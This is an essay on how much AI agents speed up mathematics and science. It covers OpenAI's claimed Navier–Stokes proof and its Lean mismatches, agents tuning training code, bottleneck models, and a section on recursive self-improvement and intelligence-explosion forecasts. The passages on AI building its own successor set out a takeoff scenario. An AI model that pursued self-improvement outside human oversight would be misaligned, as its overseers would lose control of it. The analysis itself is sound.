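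Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, but this is only a rough estimate, because one family can contain several results and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only what it judged significant. Even a rough count of attempts is useful, though. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies usually announce successes without mentioning failures, which makes it impossible to estimate what a discovery costs.

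The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others a day after publication. That left 719 manuscripts. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Three withdrawals in 722 is a low error rate, but experts need months to check a difficult proof, so one day's corrections are weak evidence about the 58 per cent of results without a Lean version.

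A correct proof may also contain less that is new than it seems to. In August OpenAI published ten results by Astra and said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported experts' objection that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The missing citations matter for credit, but researchers have always reused models from earlier work. John Hopfield took an energy formula from magnetism, and Paul Dirac took his brackets from classical mechanics. A system that has read most of the literature can try many more such combinations than a person can, and some of the problems it can solve are probably ones whose solutions were already scattered in pieces across different journals.

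### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's most famous claim came a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's F = ma to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, with suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and f any outside force. Engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

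OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. Two of the official problem's four versions ask for a breakdown, and both allow an outside force, although the force gives the mathematician more freedom to construct one.

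OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on every version of each open problem, and on some easier ones. About 100 agents took 50 hours to answer the same question for the Euler equations, in which the viscosity ν is zero. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

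The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text on this problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that a customer would have paid around $22 million for them. That is 500 times the average cost of Epoch's Erdős solutions, so hard problems are expensive for machines too. People also chose the problems, decided which to drop and directed the flow of ideas.

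### What the computer checked

Lean checks that every step in the code follows from the steps before it, but it cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about or whether the code matches the accompanying paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a chatbot can translate a flawed proof into a formal proof that passes verification. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot wrote a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, and anyone who treated that as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

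Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one estimate, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so is weaker. Another estimate differs between the paper and the Lean code in both form and proof. They say the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they do not claim that it is wrong.

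Anders Hansen, the senior member of the team, believes that the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the published explanation still needs ordinary refereeing. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September of an outside audit comparing the formal statement with Clay's. To qualify for Clay's Millennium Prize, a solution must appear in an approved publication and then survive at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

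On 26 October OpenAI announced three more claims, including a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical basis of particle physics, which it has shown only to a committee of physicists. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force.

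Reports differ on how thoroughly the Riemann proof has been checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that the formal statement matches the actual Riemann hypothesis. Both can be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof. The new proof about fluid equations is less certain because it depends on a numerical certificate that its authors have not yet released.

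Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the parts of the argument that Claude supplied. Other mathematicians can still use the theorem, but a new method is often more useful than the theorem it first proved, and nobody can apply a method to another problem without understanding it. People must now do a larger share of their work after the proof exists. Unless machines also learn to explain their proofs, the effort needed to understand them will limit how much each result helps later mathematicians.

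### Agents that improve AI systems

In AI research, the early evidence fits the apple-picking model more closely. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent work on a program that trains a small language model. The agent changed the program, trained the model for about five minutes on one processor, kept the change if the result improved, and tried again. Cunningham and Shetty report that in about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept reduced the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11 per cent.

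Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand and had missed these improvements. He called them real but not yet "ground-breaking". Most were small adjustments to settings, worth about half a per cent each on average. Some changed the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training, and a gain from that is closer to luck than to discovery. When he gave the agents open-ended problems, they tended not to try anything bold. Seven hundred runs of five minutes take 58 hours, so nearly all the time must have gone on waiting for training to finish, and an agent that thought ten times faster would have saved very little time.

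A public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible allows a rough comparison of AI systems with people. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 improvements. One of the best human ideas, a new way of adjusting the model's internal numbers during training, saved 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Of two improvements credited partly to AI systems, one saved about 1.2 per cent by replacing slow code with faster library routines, and the other saved about 0.9 per cent by combining two operations on the graphics processor. The AI systems joined after people had already made most of the savings, which partly explains why their improvements were smaller. The human ideas also differed in kind, because other projects could reuse them.

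When people and AI agents worked on the same AI engineering tasks, the agents improved faster at first but then levelled off, while people kept improving and overtook them, as predicted. Other agents have beaten experts on narrow tasks. One made a piece of code for AlphaFold run over 15 per cent faster than the best human version, using a strategy that the experts recognised as their own but better executed.

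All these tasks came with a score for the agent to improve, and even then many of the gains were shallow. Cunningham and Shetty cite several benchmarks in which agents made code faster without discovering new algorithms. One of the largest gains, a 142-fold speed-up, came from replacing plain Python with standard routines for matrix arithmetic. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it harder to improve the main training of large models, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

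### How much the machine added

It can be hard to tell which results an AI agent found by itself. OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind its 722 manuscripts, according to International Business Times, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much people steered a search.

Suppose a laboratory works on a problem for years and shares its findings with an AI system, which then supplies the last step. The system's contribution is useful, but it was possible only because of the earlier human work. Crediting the system with the whole discovery would overstate h and greatly understate the work the discovery took. Mathematicians can at least compare a new proof with the published literature, but in a laboratory science much of the earlier knowledge is in notebooks and conversations, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the system added.

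### When one result opens the next

The apple-picking model fixes the number of apples at the start. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that this leaves out an important effect, because a human discovery can bring further discoveries within an agent's reach. An agent's own discoveries can do the same. Suppose that each result makes m new results reachable on average. An agent that could reach N results at the start will then eventually find

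N · (1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m)

If m is 0.5, it finds twice as many as the model predicts, and if m is 0.9, it finds ten times as many. If m is 1 or more, the supply never runs out. In AI research, some discoveries also raise h by making the agents better.

The Navier–Stokes work is evidence that m is above zero, since OpenAI gave its agents the Euler solution to build on. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that its disproof of a conjecture about distances between points has inspired further results. Nobody has a good estimate of m, and the Erdős benchmark can't provide one. Thomas Bloom chose problems that should not follow immediately from one another, so solving one makes few of the others easier to solve. An agent that could keep solving problems closely related to its earlier solutions would still appear to have hit its limit on this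 benchmark.

Agents may also be solving problems faster than people pose good ones. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only the ability to answer questions, and that Erdős was as famous for asking questions as for answering them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what a crucial lemma should state is often much harder than proving it.

The race to solve known problems could reduce the supply of new ones. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's work turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a forced version of the Euler problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that the company took up the subject after learning of their method. OpenAI denies seeing their work before it was published and acknowledges that they solved that problem first. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Tao warned that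 a mere rumour can now draw a huge AI effort to a problem before the people who opened it up have developed it fully. He fears that researchers will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Scientists published far less after 1914, when they lost access to the best new work abroad, and mathematicians would similarly lose access to each other's best ideas if they hid them from AI systems.

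## How much a new intelligence could speed up science

OpenAI's agents took days over a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but they needed no equipment except computers. To estimate what such systems could do for science in general, we need to know how quickly discoveries get harder, how much of research can't be shortened by thinking, and whether the discoveries lead to better machines.

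### A thousand times the research effort

Charles Jones's equation gives an answer for the case in which research effort is a single input and nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Suppose that knowledge in a field is growing at a rate g when machines raise research effort to N times its present level and keep it there. Growth jumps to N·g, then slows as the stock of knowledge rises from its starting value A₀:

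(dA/dt) / A = N · g · (A/A₀)^(−β)

It follows that (A/A₀)^β rises by the same amount, β·g·N, every year. After t years,

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + β · g · N · t

The table shows what happens when g is 1 per cent a year and N is 1,000.

| β | Rise after one year | Rise after ten years | Growth rate in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 243-fold | 4 million-fold | 48% |
| 1 | 11-fold | 101-fold | 10% |
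| 3.1 (American economy) | 3.1-fold | 6.4-fold | 3.2% |
| 7.2 (corn seed) | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4% |

The table shows that the speedup depends almost entirely on which β applies. It doesn't give a range of forecasts for science as a whole, because the values of β come from different sectors and there is no agreed β for all of science.

At a value of 3.1, a thousand times today's effort would triple knowledge in the first year, then take nine more years to double it again. Those ten years would contain 10,000 years of work at the present rate, but would produce only as much growth as 186 years at a steady 1 per cent. Most of the extra effort would be wasted, but 186 years of growth in ten would still change the world.

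The formula does not account for physical limits. If the chip row used the actual growth rate of transistor counts, 35 per cent a year, instead of 1 per cent, it would show a rise by a factor of about 10^14, and a processor would contain more transistors than atoms. A β measured over forty years of steady progress may not hold for another decade at a thousand times the effort.

Duplication matters even more. A thousand copies of one AI model may all have the same ideas. The estimates of β assume no duplication, so if output grows only with the square root of effort, they also roughly halve. The ten-year rise is then 3.1-fold for the economy instead of 6.4-fold, and about 16-fold for chips instead of 4 million-fold.

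### The part of research that can't be shortened

These results assume that machines multiply every kind of research effort, including telescopes and patients. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out what happens when they don't. If a share s of the time can't be shortened and the rest goes S times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/S)

However large S becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s.

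In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy applies the formula to several fields. He guesses that AI could speed up about 90 per cent of the work in pure mathematics and 30 per cent in commercial aviation, where engineers have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. Those shares limit the overall speedup to tenfold in mathematics and 1.4-fold in aviation. He offers them as illustrations and accepts that they could change as AI improves.

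Even a small bottleneck greatly changes the earlier results. If s is 0.1 and everything else goes a thousand times as fast, research as a whole goes only 9.9 times as fast. At that speed, ten years bring a 1.6-fold rise when β is 3.1 and a 2.5-fold rise when β is 0.2, so the large earlier gap between the two cases almost disappears. In most laboratory sciences, s probably matters more than β.

The limit of 1/s assumes that laboratories go on spending their money as before. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes they can reallocate it. About a third of research spending goes to things other than pay. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, only two-thirds of the work would remain, and research would go 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories could also spend the money they saved on the remaining tasks and make those 1.5 times as fast,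 for a total speedup of 2.25 times. The limit becomes 1/s², where s is now the share of spending on tasks that AI doesn't improve.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending left, s | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All non-labour tasks and a quarter of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All non-labour tasks and nine-tenths of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

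To speed research up tenfold, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers now do, no matter how well it did the tasks it already performed.

The results depend on how much a weak step holds back the others. Benjamin Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields, and their median matches the formula above. These estimates are based on differences between the people on research teams, so they may not hold for machines. Jones, an economist, also points out that computers now do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate.

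Extra money can shorten some delays, for example by buying a laboratory a second microscope. It can't make a patient relapse sooner, and 1/s is the better guide for that kind of waiting. But 1/s limits only the speed of each project, so many projects can still run at once. If one trial takes five years, a hundred trials run at the same time can also take five years, provided that someone can pay for them and find the patients.

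### Mathematics, medicines and colliders

In mathematics, s can be close to zero. Duraisamy's tenfold limit was far too low for OpenAI's proof about fluids. That limit may be more accurate if a result counts as finished only when other mathematicians understand it, because people read no faster than before.

The time it takes to build colliders limits how fast collider physics can advance. A physicist who could think infinitely fast would still have to wait until about 2046 for the Future Circular Collider. Better analysis could extract more information from existing collisions, but a method that doubled the number of useful events would improve precision by only about 40 per cent.

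People disagree most about medicine. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI systems. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of AI systems, each more able than a Nobel laureate and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more thinking when everything else stays the same. Cells grow at their own pace, data may be missing, some systems are too complicated to predict, and laws and habits slow things down. He accepts that particle physicists might do little better with superhuman intelligence unless it helped them build an accelerator sooner.

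He forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. By Amdahl's formula, the share of the work that cannot be sped up, s, must be no more than 10 per cent for a tenfold speed-up and no more than 1 per cent for a hundredfold one.

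Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or expensive equipment. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. He concludes that hundreds of such discoveries may be possible for someone who can connect what biologists already know.

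This argument relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks obvious now because it worked, and nobody lists the bacterial curiosities from the 1980s that led nowhere. Someone in 1990 would have had to test many of them to find the useful one. The argument also ignores diminishing returns. If biology behaved like the American economy, with β at 3.1 and growth of 1 per cent a year, ten times the research effort for ten years would produce about 46 years of progress, not 100. That is slightly below the bottom of his range, so diminishing returns lower his forecast without refuting it.

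He points out that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and a trial needs many patients to detect so small a benefit. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA Covid vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is realistic. But the vaccines were a favourable case, because so many people were catching the disease that a difference between the groups soon appeared. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug takes longer because it has to run until patients' memories decline.

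Better predictions could also reduce the number of trials. Suppose that one candidate drug in ten succeeds in people. If a model raised this to one in two, each successful drug would need two trials on average instead of ten, although no trial would be shorter. Anima Anandkumar, who develops AI methods for physics, thinks this is how AI could help science most. In her view, ideas are not scarce, and a system that only proposes more of them gives scientists more to sort through. She wants models that can simulate physical processes accurately enough to replace many experiments.

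This could shrink s a great deal in fields where researchers know the laws or have plenty of data. But Duraisamy points out that AI weather forecasts depended on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways to combine them with sensor measurements. A simulation also can't reveal a particle or a side effect that its makers didn't know to include. People can therefore trust simulated experiments most when they are similar to real ones that someone has already done.

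### How much the existing data can tell

Some of Amodei's readers think he overestimates how much science depends on experiments. Human brains differ greatly in ability even though they all weigh about the same and use about 20 watts, so the upper limit of intelligence may be far above the best of them. The known laws of physics are also short enough to fit on a postcard. On this view, experiments beyond those needed to find the laws mainly save calculation, and a much better mind would need far fewer of them.

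The history of science partly supports this. The old sightings of Uranus and Andrei Lupas's protein data both contained answers that people took years to extract. Archives probably hold many more such cases, and a machine that could read everything would be well placed to find them.

But the argument from three frames of a falling apple fails because data can settle a question only if the rival answers predict different data. The laws on the postcard also don't specify what exists. They allow countless kinds of living cell, for example, so someone has to look at real cells to learn which ones evolved. Even if all of a cell's parts were known, Kohn's exponential wall would stop anyone from calculating its exact behaviour. Most people who hold this view accept that a superintelligence would need some new data. They dispute how much it would need, which nobody yet knows.

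For some questions, no amount of intelligence would be enough. Writing for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this claim on chaos, the exponential growth of small errors. If an error doubles in a time T, a forecast stays useful for about

T × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

If the errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by about twenty. Detailed weather forecasts currently become worse than the historical average for the date after about ten days. Precision can't improve forever, because quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know both the position and speed of an atom, and chaos can magnify even that uncertainty until it affects large objects.

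Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. Nobody can predict the day of a storm next year, but people can estimate the average number of storms. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

The limit also affects forecasts more than discoveries. Newton's law was still true even though nobody could work out where Lexell's comet went. Engineers can often avoid the problem by measuring a system frequently and correcting it, as a pilot does in turbulent air. Chaos would seriously hold back a science that had to predict individual brains or economies years ahead, but it would hold back a search for new materials much less.

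### Searching combinations of ideas

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect AI to speed up science by improving the search for promising combinations. They divide research into choosing a question, thinking of an idea, designing something that embodies it, and testing. Each stage involves far more combinations than anyone could try, and AI can rank the promising ones. It has helped most with design, where there are often large datasets to learn from, and their main example is AlphaFold. They expect human judgement to remain necessary for at least ten years, especially where data are scarce.

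Their forecast is modest. They would call it transformational if AI doubled long-run economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year. Yet their equation for scientific progress is more generous than the bottleneck models:

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

Each word stands for how productive scientists are at that stage. Under the formula, if designs improve a hundredfold and nothing else changes, science becomes a hundred times as productive. But if a project consists of four successive stages of three months each, instant design would cut it from twelve months to nine. The equation also sets φ at 1, so discoveries don't become harder in proportional terms. The formula contains hardly any bottlenecks, though Agrawal and colleagues discuss their importance at length.

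A model that ranks possible experiments makes little practical difference until its ranking is very good. Suppose a chemist is looking for the one mixture of three ingredients, chosen from a thousand, that has a certain property, and a laboratory can test a thousand mixtures a year. There are about 166 million possible mixtures. If the model placed the right one in the top 1 per cent, the laboratory would still have 1.7 million to test, which could take up to about 1,700 years. If the model placed it in the top thousand, testing would take at most a year.

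Good tools may also change what scientists choose to study. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models an AI system that can answer questions between known results but not beyond them. If doctors know what doses of 10 and 50 milligrams of a drug do, the system can predict the effect of 30 but not of 100. In the model, scientists ignore the system when it can fill only very narrow gaps between results. When it can fill moderate gaps, they may choose less adventurous questions, so that their discoveries are close enough to earlier ones for the AI to work out what lies between. They become more adventurous only when it can fill wide gaps. Gans does not regard the more cautious choices as a loss, since they make the knowledge more useful, but they differ from the bold search across distant fields that enthusiasts describe.

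### Whether AI could slow science down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have suggested that AI might slow science. This could happen if AI made papers easier to write but discoveries no easier to make or check. Reviewers would spend more time on weak papers, and researchers would have to read more to find anything useful. Suppose a field's scientists receive 100 claims a month, 20 of them important, and have time to check all 100. If AI triples the number of claims but adds no important ones, they will check only about seven important claims a month, unless they can tell in advance which claims are important.

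Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 per cent. This gives some support to the worry that AI narrows research, but it doesn't show that science has slowed. Productive scientists may have been the first to adopt AI, and a narrowing of less than 5 per cent is small compared with a threefold difference in output. Another study they cite suggests that AI can also broaden research, because after AlphaFold 2 appeared, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structures nobody had known before.

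AI could also make companies more cautious by shortening the time that each new product earns money. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which at first encourages ambitious research. But it also helps rivals, so better products arrive sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may prefer small improvements that they can finish quickly. Total progress can still rise because these improvements come more often.

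The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion is that computers can also do some of the checking, as Lean does for proofs. But when checking a claim means repeating an experiment, AI may produce claims much faster than laboratories can test them. The danger therefore seems greatest in fields with the largest s.

### When discoveries buy more research

So far, the machines have supplied a fixed amount of effort. If their discoveries lead to better or cheaper machines, effort will grow with knowledge. Suppose it grows as A^k, so that a doubling of knowledge multiplies research effort by 2^k. Then

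(dA/dt) / A = g · (A/A₀)^(k − β)

If k is less than β, growth slows as knowledge accumulates, because the difficulty of discovery rises faster than the research effort that discoveries make possible. If k equals β, growth is steady. If k is greater than β, growth accelerates without outside help.

An economy that spends a fixed share of its income on research machines whose price stays constant has a k of about 1. That is between the β of 0.2 for chips and the β of 3.1 for the American economy. Falling machine prices would raise k.

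Acceleration can be slow. If the growth rate g starts at 1 per cent and k exceeds β by 0.5, g takes a century to double. In the equation, it reaches infinity only after 200 years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if AI did all AI research, progress would slow down if each improvement raised the difficulty of the next one more than it raised AI's ability to make it. The British mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too certain when he wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

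They apply the condition to algorithms, the methods that developers use to train AI. Here A is efficiency, so if A doubles, a model of the same ability needs half the computing to train. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then does more of the research. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Efficiency has recently tripled each year while research effort, counting both people and computing, also roughly tripled. That makes β about 1.
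2. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. To gain one point, developers need roughly 15 per cent more efficient algorithms or 15 per cent more computing.
3. With β at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point of ability raises research effort by at least the same 15 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, which makes k about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

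The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it rests on what people said about their own work. Another survey, of technical workers, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give at most about 4 per cent a point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. One recent estimate is that efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and by the engineers' figure the loop would already be sustaining itself. The threshold would rise again if effort was also growing much faster, which is quite possible, since OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

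The conclusion that current loops are too weak is therefore a reasonable guess, but one new measurement could overturn it. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, total efficiency would only double. In the apple-picking model, an acceleration could similarly end early if agents quickly run out of improvements they can find. New algorithms may also need larger computers to reach their full value. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

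In a pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of AI's effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the earlier ones, because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress.

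A loop of this kind might improve only AI's ability to do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Other sciences would gain a much larger N, but their experiments would take as long as before.

Charles Jones expects "weak links" to limit growth even after AI has automated much of the production of goods and ideas, according to Bazzichi and colleagues. These are the tasks that machines do worst, and while they remain slow, improving other tasks adds little. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others gave the best reply in 2026, showing that growth can still explode if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

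The disagreement is about how fast s, the share of research that can't be sped up, will fall. If s is one half, research can become at most twice as fast. If s then halved every year, the limit would reach 64-fold after five years. In mathematics and software, s could conceivably fall that fast. In medicine, machines would have to replace animal experiments and human trials with something doctors and regulators trusted as much. To earn that trust, the machines would first have to predict the results of many real trials correctly.
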